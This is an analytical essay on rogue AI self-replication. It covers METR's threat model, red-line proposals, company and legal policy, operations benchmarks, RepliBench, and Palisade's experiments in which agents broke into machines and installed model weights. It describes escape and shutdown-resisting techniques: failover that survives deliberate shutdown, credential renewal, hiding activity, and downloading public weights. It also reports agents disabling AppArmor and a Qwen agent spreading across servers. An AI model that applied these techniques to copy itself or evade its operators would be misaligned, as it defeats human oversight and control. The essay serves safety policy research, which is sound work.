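# Keeping a task running versus keeping oneself running: self-reference as the line for prohibited AI training

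## Rogue replication and the idea of banning it by its target

Rogue replication is a scenario in which an AI agent copies itself to new machines and keeps running there without human control. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It reads the state of a computer, issues a command, reads the result and issues another, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Companies use agents to maintain software that has to keep running. An agent that restarts a crashed web shop, moves it to a spare server and restores its data from a backup does much the same work as an agent that restarts its own process and moves its own files. Customers pay for the recovery of the web shop, but prominent scientists have asked governments to forbid an agent from recovering itself when its operator (the person or organisation with the right to start and stop it) wanted it off.

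One way to separate the two cases is by what the commands keep running, rather than by the commands themselves. A rule based on this distinction would forbid developers from training an agent on tasks aimed at the agent's own survival or copying, but would still allow ordinary reliability work.

### What there is to copy

A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights do nothing until a program called an inference server loads them into memory and uses them to answer requests. The harness is ordinary software that feeds the model prompts and carries out the commands in its replies.

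These pieces are often on different machines with different owners. A firm may run the harness on its own computers and connect over the internet to the weights in the developer's data centre. Copying the harness then produces a second harness that depends on the same server, and the developer can cut off both by closing one account. An agent can run independently only if it has the weights and an inference server to load them.

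Developers shape an agent's behaviour partly through rewards. They let the model attempt a task many times in a training environment, which is a simulated or real computer setting with a scoring rule. The rule scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of action found in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to specify these actions. For example, if the rule gives a higher score when a service still answers after an hour of simulated faults, the model becomes more likely to restart processes and keep backups, because attempts that include those actions score better.

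Suppose the rule gives 1 if the task's target, X, is still running when the hour is up, and 0 if it is not. If X is a customer's database, the task trains task persistence, the habit of keeping a job or service going through failures, restarts or interference. If X is instead the agent's own weights or processes, with the rest of the rule unchanged, the task trains self-persistence. This task has the property of self-reference, meaning that its target is the agent under training. A developer could also choose another model's inference server as X, which may be almost identical to the agent's own. Such a stand-in is called a proxy workload, and using one is the obvious way around a ban.

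### METR's threat model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the scenario in detail in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. First, a model's weights leave the developer's control because the developer publishes them, a thief steals them, or an agent copies them out. Then agents run on those weights with no human in charge, either because somebody deliberately set them loose or because they escaped from whoever deployed them.

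The agents then need money and hardware. METR estimated that 5% of the market in business email scams, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents use the proceeds to obtain chips, perhaps through shell companies or by buying gaming cards at retail, and run more copies of themselves. They spread over many hidden clusters so that if the authorities shut one down, the rest keep running. The result is a large population of agents that can do harm and that nobody can shut down.

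METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication. It still gave low priority to a dedicated evaluation threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer would have to add safeguards, because it doubted how much danger a rogue population would add. A model that can run a criminal business and hide from the police is also useful to criminals who keep it under their own control, and other dangerous uses of equally capable models may arrive sooner. This judgement, made in late 2024, was about priorities and doesn't settle whether replication is a distinct kind of act.

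Most steps in the chain have little to do with the self. Anyone can make money through fraud, and a shell company can buy chips for any purpose. The sequence is replication because the new machines load the agent's own weights, and this is the main appeal of defining the ban by its target. That approach has a limit, however, because a thief or a publisher can supply the weights at the start, so the agent can get loose without having copied anything.

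### Red lines worded by target

Existing proposals already define the prohibited act by its target. In March 2024, senior scientists from China and the West met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a short list of things AI systems must never do. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prohibits any AI system from being able to "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. This prohibition covers an agent that copies its own weights but not one that copies a customer's database, though both may use the same command.

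The next sentence of the IDAIS statement extends the line to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so an agent that builds a different but equally strong model also crosses it. The statement gives no reason for the extension. A plausible reason is that a rule covering only the system itself would be easy to get around. If so, the scientists in Beijing had already encountered the problem that proxy workloads raise for training.

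Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It has more signatures but less detail on replication. Over 300 prominent figures have signed the text, which calls on governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026 and does not mention replication. Self-replication appears only in the accompanying questions and answers, where one example of a red line is a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say the campaign endorses no specific line. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for red lines in general, but only weak evidence of support for this one.

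*AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum piece by members of the Forum's council on AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes a rule that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. This bans the conduct rather than the ability, which is what IDAIS would ban. RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into component skills, shows that an agent that can install and run an inference server for a customer has most of what it needs to install one for itself. Read strictly, a ban on the ability would therefore rule out many competent agents, unless locks on the weights count as making the agent unable to replicate. A ban on the conduct would allow these agents, but it takes effect only when an agent starts to copy itself.

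The World Economic Forum paper proposes three criteria for a workable line: the behaviour should be well defined and measurable, violating the line should cause severe harm that people plainly regard as unacceptable, and the line should apply consistently across contexts, countries and times. Compliance should also require real engineering, not just a filter on the model's outputs. The paper acknowledges that some of its own examples fall short, since whether advice helps somebody build a weapon of mass destruction depends on that person's intentions and existing knowledge. It does not class replication among the hard cases, but it also says that listing a line does not mean endorsing it as regulation.

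*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, judges a red line by whether its wording is precise enough for someone to check if a system will cross it. Regulators would define what behaviour is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. The essay suggests that replication may be easier to define than "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from an agent's ordinary use of resources to finish a job, because replication consists of identifiable actions and outcomes.

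The comparison is fair, but much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as human approval. An agent with a standing instruction to keep response times low might start a second copy of itself because traffic has doubled. Whether its operator approved the copy depends on how one reads the instruction, and firms that run agents at scale will want such instructions to be broad.

### Where replication stands in company policy

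Two leading developers now give replication less weight, or have put off deciding how much to give it. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, treated "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation but no automatic change. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that replication at the levels first considered did not call for the next tier of protection.

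The version in effect from 8 July 2026 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and development, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. None mentions replication. The misalignment threshold comes closest because it covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects on the odds of a global catastrophe. An agent that smuggled its own weights out of the company could well count, but Anthropic defines the threshold by the harm and the agent's position, not by what the agent copies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the security of model weights and the isolation of training and evaluation runs among the measures that block harmful actions outright.

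OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources for its own operations and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition applies whether or not someone told the model to do these things. A single unauthorised copy on a rented server would not qualify, though it would cross the World Economic Forum's line.

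OpenAI lists replication under its Research Categories, which are risks it studies, rather than its Tracked Categories, for which it must have safeguards ready before release. A risk can be tracked only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged the threat model for replication "not yet sufficiently mature", and the only response it sets out is to move replication to the tracked list.

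In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially for autonomous replication. He has a point about company precautions, since METR's scenario allows so many routes. But under a legal prohibition, a court or an inspector needs to know in advance what is forbidden.

OpenAI's position may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It divides the risk of losing control over a model into three tiers. One example in the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. This is close to replication, but it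 would also describe an agent that built up any other kind of capacity. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

### What the law mentions

The European Union comes closest to naming it. Recital 110 of the 2024 AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, mentions models that make copies of themselves, or "self-replicate", as one of the risks that general-purpose models may pose. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists self-replication among the capabilities a developer should consider when looking for sources of systemic risk. Neither passage prohibits it. The practices that the Act does ban, such as social scoring and manipulation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, are uses of AI by people.

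California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act addresses loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply with that law, defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer or user and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but does not list copying. The other state measures in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, from California, Texas and New York, cover matters such as the manipulation of children and unlawful deepfakes.

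China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 includes a future risk that AI may acquire outside resources and replicate itself. In all these texts, replication is a risk to assess or one possible form of lost control, and none of them makes it an offence to train an agent to replicate itself.

### Why a rule might aim at training

A ban on conduct works badly once the conduct has succeeded. In METR's scenario, the copies end up on hidden machines, so there is no one who could usefully be ordered to stop them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues more generally that fines and liability can deal with some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so the checks have to come before deployment.

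Checks before deployment imply a burden of proof that is hard to meet. According to the same essay, developers probably cannot show that a system built on a large language model will never cross a given line, because its inner workings are too opaque and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Compliance with a rule about training would be easier to check. An inspector would need to establish whether a certain kind of task was among those that shaped the model, which is a fact about the past and about the developer's own files. However, a favourable finding would prove less, since a model that was never rewarded for copying itself might still do so using skills it learned elsewhere.

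Such a rule would also bind a person. A World Economic Forum article divides red lines into those on how humans use AI, which authorities would typically enforce with penalties afterwards, and those on how AI systems behave, which may need design requirements beforehand. A ban on a kind of training belongs partly to both groups, because it forbids an act by a developer but applies before the agent has done anything.

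Some of the supervision such a ban would need has already been proposed or planned. IDAIS asked governments to register training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and to search the logs with AI for, among other things, training processes that conflict with its published principles for its models. The company also recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should have to argue that its models "have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals". That recommendation is broader than a ban on self-referential tasks. It is also much harder to check, because a model's goals have to be inferred, whereas the developer has a stored record of the training tasks it wrote or generated.

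No one appears to have proposed or rejected a ban in exactly these terms, and the case for it has to draw on separate literatures about red lines, tests of agents and the inspection of training runs. The case depends on two claims. The first is that the target, the agent's own weights and processes, distinguishes rogue replication from the legitimate work of keeping a service running. The second is that self-reference can be the basis for a verifiable ban, meaning that an outside inspector can tell whether a training task targets the agent itself and that a developer cannot get the same result by training on a stand-in.

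## Techniques shared by agents that keep a service running and agents that keep themselves running

If the target is what sets rogue replication apart, an agent should need roughly the same techniques to keep a web shop running as to keep itself running. Site reliability engineers keep web shops and other online services running when programs crash, disks fill up and colleagues release faulty updates. Researchers have published several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that test how well AI agents do this work. A benchmark has to specify the faults an agent will meet and the tools it may use, so it also describes the job fairly exactly.

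### The working parts of persistence

The simplest shared technique is restarting a process that has died. A web shop consists of many small programs, and if the payment program crashes, nobody can pay until something restarts it. The same kind of command restarts an agent's harness or its inference server, though the server takes longer to come back because the weights are large. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 repair problems on live systems and creates some of the faults by killing a process. An agent that repairs such a fault restarts a process that the test software stopped on purpose. A restart command works the same way whether the process crashed or somebody shut it down, so the agent has to find out which happened from other evidence.

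Reliability work also includes saving and restoring state, because a restarted online shop is of little use if it has lost yesterday's orders. Many databases write each change to a log first and can rebuild themselves from the log after a crash. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a recovery task of this kind, in which opening the damaged database before copying the log can destroy the records needed for the repair. Of the 18 combinations of model and agent software tested, 13 made this sort of mistake at least once.

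An agent's own state consists of its weights, which normally stay the same while it works, and any notes it keeps about the job. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts its agent in a fresh process every two minutes and preserves only a private folder of files between sessions. The agent continues its work by reading what the previous session wrote. Anyone who backs up such a folder with the weights and the harness can resume the agent on another machine.

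Services also keep spare copies on other machines. One of the applications in SRE-Marathon is a demonstration web shop that runs duplicate programs in two separate zones, so the shop stays up when a single component fails. The equivalent for an agent is a second copy of its weights on a machine with an inference server ready to load them. Making that copy is the step at which persistence becomes replication. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but administrators routinely move database backups of that size. An agent is in one respect easier to duplicate than a shop, because copies of a weights file stay identical unless somebody trains one further. Copies of a busy database drift apart and need repair, which is the subject of another InfraBench task.

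Spare copies help only if requests reach them, so a service needs failover, which switches requests from a copy that has stopped responding to one that still works. In a web shop, a health check detects the failure and a router sends customers to the other zone. An agent would have failover if its harness held the addresses of two inference servers and a rule to try the second when the first failed. That rule would also keep the agent running after a deliberate shutdown of the first server, even if whoever wrote it had only power cuts in mind.

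Programs prove their identity to each other with keys and certificates, which can expire or stop matching. Gao and colleagues based one task on a real incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a host, and its new key no longer matched the one in a central registry, so clients could not fetch their data. The agent had to restore trust between the machines. An agent's own credentials include the key to its cloud account and the key to any outside server that holds its weights. Revoking those keys is one of the easiest ways for an operator to stop an agent, so skill at renewing credentials could weaken an important control.

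When traffic rises, a service needs more computing power. SRE-Marathon includes a scaling tool that runs more copies of a program on machines the operator already pays for. An agent could use a similar tool to run more copies of itself, but an agent without an operator has no account to charge. It would have to find money and perhaps pass an identity check, which an agent looking after a web shop doesn't need to do.

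All of this depends on noticing trouble in time. Tian and colleagues give the agent alerts from 44 automatic rules about errors, delays and failing components, but don't tell it when a fault has begun. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alerts were compatible with more than one fault active at the time, so the agent had to work out what was wrong. An agent that monitored its own operation would look for similar signs, such as a failing disk or a key about to expire. It might also read a message from its operator that the server will shut down on Friday. A maintenance agent should read such messages too, since it needs to know which outages are planned.

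Security specialists know much of this list as techniques that attackers use. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, defines persistence as the techniques intruders use to keep their access to a system "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Its examples include adding code that runs when a machine starts. Administrators add start-up code for the same technical reason, to bring a service back after a reboot, but unlike intruders they have permission to be on the machine.

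### RepliBench and the institute's trend figures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured these skills as part of autonomous replication. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining resources such as money and computing power, replicating onto new machines, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control for long periods. The benchmark has 20 task families, with 86 individual tasks according to AISI's diagram but 65 according to the accompanying text.

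The tasks cover separate steps. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it moves model weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. AISI's example from the persistence domain is a family called Command & Control, in which the agent follows a fixed specification to build a system for directing a network of machines. Criminals use such systems to control hijacked computers, but a company with a few hundred servers also needs a way to send them instructions. AISI's summary doesn't mention an administrator trying to take the network down, so the task, as described, tests whether the agent can build the system more than whether it can evade a shutdown.

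AISI's self-replication tasks may not involve the agent's own weights. The task family closest to rogue replication, Recursive Replication, tests whether an agent can set up copies of itself across a network and whether each copy can then do the same. AISI describes a copy as serving "a set of model weights" and running an agent script, but does not say that the weights are those of the model under test. Its later results cover closed models as well as open ones, and developers of closed models rarely give their weights to outsiders, so the tests of those models probably used substitute weights. If so, a leading benchmark for self-replication uses what a ban on self-referential training would class as a proxy workload. This does little harm to the benchmark, because AISI wants to be able to argue that a model which fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, and that argument depends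 on the agent's skill, regardless of whose weights it copies.

AISI ran the benchmark on seven leading models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is a generous measure for a crime that has to stay hidden, since failed attempts could alert somebody. Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency transfer. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but never passed a check that required a selfie and a matching forged identity card. They also struggled to get past realistic security around model weights and to set up "robust and persistent agent deployments from scratch".

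According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The domains' order of difficulty had changed little. In the third quarter of 2025, the five strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. These figures are a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

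The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a real replicator would have to complete several in a row without being detected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. When AISI published these results, it had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

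The weak domains overlap most with ordinary operations work. Maintaining a web shop doesn't require a forged identity card, but it routinely involves installing software on a new machine so that it survives a reboot. Building a system from scratch was also among the hardest jobs in InfraBench, where only one of the 18 combinations averaged a perfect score on setting up a distributed storage system. Better training for operations agents would therefore probably improve the skills that held models back on RepliBench, though AISI has not published a test of that link.

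### The same skills in commercial training

Operations benchmarks reward survival much as the scoring rule in the previous section did, by giving a point if the target is still running. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes one when the alert has cleared. An agent can pass such checks with a fix that lasts five minutes, so newer tests require more durable repairs.

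Incident-Arena consists of 20 tasks on realistic business applications. After the agent finishes, the test software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and the repair has to hold. The repair must also leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope, so an agent cannot pass by emptying a queue or cutting off the traffic. The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of its attempts. In InfraBench, which scores each requirement separately, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair lasted and 38.9% on cleaning up afterwards, although the clean-up checks came from only two tasks.

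Agents' performance varies with how closely a test resembles a working day. In SREGym, different pairings of agent and model repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems. In SRE-Marathon, which injects about sixty overlapping faults in an hour, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often connected the alerts to the right incident but almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. Current agents therefore have the techniques but apply them unevenly when faults overlap and time is short.

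A benchmark score shows only that a skill was tested, but *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of training. It describes how a team led by the Chinese company Tencent trained a model on 15,000 tasks in a real command-line environment. System administration made up 13.8% of the tasks, and setting up software environments another 10.4%. The model received a reward for each attempt based on how many automatic checks the finished system passed. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 49.4% before the reward training to 64.0% after it. The trained model scored 88.9% on the system administration tasks in that set.

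Other work deals directly with failed services. *E2E-REME* (2026) presents a model trained by reinforcement learning to repair applications made of many small programs, and tests it in realistic industrial settings. Clark and colleagues report that SREGym has played a part in the releases of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, though they do not say whether either company trained on it. Tian and colleagues suggest that the metrics in SRE-Marathon could serve as training objectives, because they come from records of the system's behaviour and need no AI judge. A ban on training agents in the techniques of persistence would therefore affect an existing line of business.

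Incident-Arena, from the same literature, is a good example of task persistence that gives an agent no reason to preserve itself. Each agent has an hour. If it is still working when the time runs out, the test software sends its process a request to exit and forcibly ends it two minutes later. The final measurement of the service then runs for three minutes with no agent present. An agent earns its score by leaving a service that works without it, and would get no credit for staying alive past the deadline. Developers could easily build the same feature into training tasks.

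### Hiding and resisting a stop

Hiding is one of two rogue-agent techniques that have no obvious counterpart in reliability work. Engineers want to see what their systems are doing. In SRE-Marathon, the agents have a tool for filing incident reports, and the test software records every action they take. An agent running without its operator's knowledge would have to keep its activity out of such records or disguise it.

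The other is resisting a stop, which is harder to define because reliable services already resist some attempts to stop them. Many run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over a group of machines and replaces the ones that die. If an administrator kills a single program by hand, Kubernetes will usually start another within seconds, as designed. To stop the service for good, the administrator sets the desired number of copies to zero, and Kubernetes stops replacing them. A well-run service therefore withstands accidents and clumsy interventions but still has a working off switch. An agent resists a stop in the sense that matters here when it keeps the off switch from working or prevents the person entitled to use it from doing so.

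MITRE's catalogue now makes a similar division. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April edition split the old category of defence evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a guide from the security vendor D3 Security, defines stealth as hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour and impairment as disabling or weakening security controls.

Agents sometimes weaken a security control while making an honest repair. Gao and colleagues had an AI judge review the commands that agents issued in InfraBench. Two of the flagged commands turned off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do, across a seven-machine storage system. The agents disabled all of AppArmor because one of its rules was blocking the installation. These were only two of more than 16,000 commands, and no one was trying to stop the agents. Still, an inspector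 who looked only for disabled security controls would flag some agents that were merely careless.

Software can hide and resist removal without anything like self-awareness, and ordinary malware has done both for decades. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, was a fixed program that copied itself from machine to machine. Robert Morris, the graduate student who wrote it, made it hard to detect and read so that other programmers could not easily kill it. Before installing itself, the program checked whether a machine already had a copy. An administrator could have blocked it by faking a "yes", so Morris had the program install itself one time in seven even when the answer was "yes".

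The worm copied its own code, so its copying was self-referential, but it had no understanding of itself or of the people trying to remove it. It followed methods that Morris had worked out in advance. Other malware hides and protects something else. A rootkit, for instance, conceals other programs on a machine. A program can therefore hide and resist being stopped whether or not it is protecting itself. An AI agent poses a different danger because it can work out a new method when the old one fails, and it could do this to protect itself or anything else.

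### Six test workloads

The comparison leaves three possible criteria for prohibited training: what the agent keeps running, which techniques it uses, and whether the operator wants that thing kept running. These tend to occur together in real incidents, but the six training tasks in the table below separate them.

| Workload | Target | Technique | Operator's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keep a web shop up through failures | A customer's web shop | Restarts, backups, spare copies, failover | Yes |
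| B. Keep another developer's model serving | Another model's weights and inference server | As in A, applied to an inference server | Yes |
| C. Keep the agent's own server up at the operator's request | The agent's own weights and inference server | As in B | Yes |
| D. Keep a dummy service alive while a simulated administrator tries to stop it | A program with no users and no value | Restarts and failover, with hiding and resistance to a stop | No |
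| E. Copy another model to new machines under the same opposition | Another model's weights | Copying weights and starting a server elsewhere, with hiding and resistance to a stop | No |
| F. Copy the agent's own weights to new machines under the same opposition | The agent's own weights | As in E | No |

The last column describes the scenario inside each task. In reality, the developer wrote and approved all six tasks, and the administrator in D, E and F is software or another model playing a role. A rule about consent would have to refer to the simulated operator's consent. Otherwise, every exercise a developer set for its own model would count as authorised.

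The commands for B and C may differ only in a file path and a network address. A customer could also reasonably want C. For example, a hospital that runs an agent on its own machines might ask it to look after the whole installation, including the server that holds the agent's weights. F has the same target as C, but in F the agent copies the weights against the operator's wishes.

E and F use the same techniques without consent and differ only in their target. A prohibition based on self-reference would forbid F and allow E, although a model trained on E would practise nearly every step that F requires. It would also allow D, and it would forbid C unless it made an exception for maintenance that an operator had requested. A prohibition based on the simulated operator's consent would forbid D, E and F and allow C. Both rules permit A and B and forbid F, so the choice between them depends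 on how C, D and E should be treated.

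## Experiments in which agents copied another model instead of themselves

An agent that copies another model's weights to a new machine should, in principle, issue the same commands as an agent that copies its own. Several published experiments allow a rough check, because some of their agents copied themselves and others copied a different model. In each case the researchers told the agent to make the copy, so the results measure ability but don't show whether an agent would try it unasked.

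The agents copied different things mainly because some of them had no access to their own weights. A language model takes in text and produces text, and it does not read its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model therefore cannot normally copy itself the way a program copies a file, although an agent with access to a file system could copy the file that holds its weights. Anybody can put an open-weight model's file on the same machine as the agent, because the developer has published the weights. The weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT stay on the developer's servers, so the agent's computer has no such file to copy.

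### Early tests with open models

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Over ten trials, Llama produced a working copy 50% of the time and Qwen 90%. In one scenario, the agent had to notice that it was about to be shut down and copy itself before that happened. In another, it had to make a copy that would make further copies.

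The Fudan team wrote that an agent usually began by exploring its surroundings and trying to understand "its own composition and running mechanism". The work then looked much like ordinary repair, and when a file was missing or two programs conflicted, the agent often killed the conflicting process or rebooted the machine.

The online critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* pointed to gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, which could still be on the same computer. With ten trials, a model that succeeds in five could also have a true success rate from about a quarter to three quarters.

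All of these agents copied themselves, so the study doesn't compare self-copying with copying another model. It does show that fairly ordinary models could copy themselves almost two years ago, provided somebody gave them access to the place where the copy would go.

### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made the agent gain access to the target machine on its own. Pan and colleagues had reached 70% in 2025 with a smaller Qwen model, but their agent had direct access from the start.

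Most of Palisade's runs used two simulated machines on an isolated network. The agent worked on one, and the other ran a small web application with a deliberate weakness. The agent had to break into the second machine, find a login with administrator rights and install a working copy of a model, including its inference server and harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not, so the team put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B (122 billion parameters) on the agent's machine and told Claude and GPT to copy those instead. The table gives the number of runs that reached each step, excluding runs where the agent refused the task.

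| Step reached | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to copy | Its own | Its own | Qwen3.5-122B's | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Found the web application | 45 | 48 | 35 | 36 |
| Obtained a login | 34 | 28 | 35 | 36 |
| Logged in to the target machine | 31 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
| Gained administrator rights | 30 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
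| Found the model files | 12 | 27 | 35 | 34 |
| Got the weights onto the target machine | 9 | 27 | 35 | 29 |
| Started the inference server | 9 | 16 | 34 | 12 |
| Copy answered requests | 9 (19%) | 16 (33%) | 29 (81%) | 12 (33%) |

The totals don't suggest that copying oneself requires a special skill. If it did, the Qwen models should have had trouble with steps that Claude and GPT completed easily, but Qwen3.6-27B installed itself exactly as often as GPT-5.4 installed another developer's model.

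### Where it matters whose weights they are

The break-in consists of the steps an agent takes to gain administrator rights. An agent would take the same steps to steal customer records, and they are equally hard whichever model's weights it copies.

Finding the model files is the step where an agent's self-knowledge could matter, because an agent that copies itself may first have to work out which model it is. Air and colleagues worded the instruction for this step in three ways for the Qwen agents. By default, they told the agent to use the weights and configuration on its current machine. In another version they named the model, and in the last they told the agent to examine its own deployment and reproduce it. Only the last version requires self-knowledge, and an agent can get what it needs by reading the inference server's settings. The team did not publish success rates for each wording.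 A large gap between the versions would have been evidence that self-reference makes the task harder.

Claude and GPT received the model's name and location, which may have helped them. If the team had asked them to find their own weights, every run would have ended at this step, no matter how skilled the agent was.

An agent's ability to transfer a model's weights depends on whether it has permission to read the file and on the file's size. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and some runs failed because the transfer ran out of time. A file of that size takes just as long to send whether it contains the agent's own weights or another model's.

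Starting the server depends on the hardware and software of the machine receiving the copy. Qwen3.5-122B needs two Nvidia H100 chips, while Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single, older A100. Agents had trouble with this step both when copying themselves and when copying another model. Qwen3.6-27B failed to start the server in 11 of the 27 runs where it had its own weights in place, and GPT-5.4 failed in 17 of 29 runs with Qwen's weights.

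Copying another model can take an agent a little more work than copying itself. One of the prompts for Claude and GPT told the agent to bring its own harness and adjust it to use the local model. An open-weight agent that copies itself can move its weights and harness together without adjusting the harness.

Which model was copied matters more once the copy is running, because the copy has to do the next break-in. When Qwen3.5-122B copied itself, the new copy had the same abilities. Air and colleagues set these copies to work on further machines, where they produced another working copy in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team then stopped it.

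Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, succeeded in 81% of its runs, but the model it copied had succeeded in 19% of its own. When an agent copies a weaker model, the copies it makes are less likely to replicate in turn. The danger here depends on how capable the copied model is, and an agent that installed a different model as strong as itself would produce a population just as hard to contain as one made of its own copies. This supports the IDAIS scientists' decision to include other, equally strong systems in their red line.

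### Agents that downloaded the public copy

In some successful runs, the agent never moved the weights from its own machine. It worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded the weights from there to the target. Air and colleagues had not suggested this. They saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6, which was installing Qwen's weights.

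A Qwen agent trying to install itself can take the same shortcut. Locking the weights file where the agent works would not stop it, because it can download an identical file from elsewhere. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the access barrier for that version. The shortcut is also awkward for rule-makers, because an agent that downloads a public copy of its own model hasn't touched its own files.

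### Why the success rates cannot settle the matter

Too many other things changed along with the target for the Palisade figures to serve as a controlled comparison. The most important was the model doing the copying. Air and colleagues also tested older versions of Claude and GPT with the same Qwen weights as the target. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their runs. Even with the target held fixed, the success rate ranged from 0% to 81%. Differences of that size could hide a fairly large effect of copying oneself.

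The harnesses also differed. Qwen3.5-122B ran in Codex CLI and the smaller Qwen models in Qwen Code CLI, both general-purpose tools for coding agents. Claude and GPT ran in a harness the team had written.

Claude and GPT each did the whole job as one agent, while a Qwen agent broke in and then had to launch a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of space in its context window. Much of Qwen3.5-122B's poor performance comes from this handover. It gained administrator rights in 30 runs, but a second agent started in only 15.

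The published counts allow a crude correction for the handover. Among runs in which the second agent had started, Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 9 of 15 and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 27, about 60% for each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which started with administrator rights and copied another model, succeeded in 29 of 35 runs (83%) and 12 of 34 (35%). The rates for self-copying fall between these two. The samples are small and the starting points differ slightly, but nothing in the results suggests that copying oneself is harder than copying another model.

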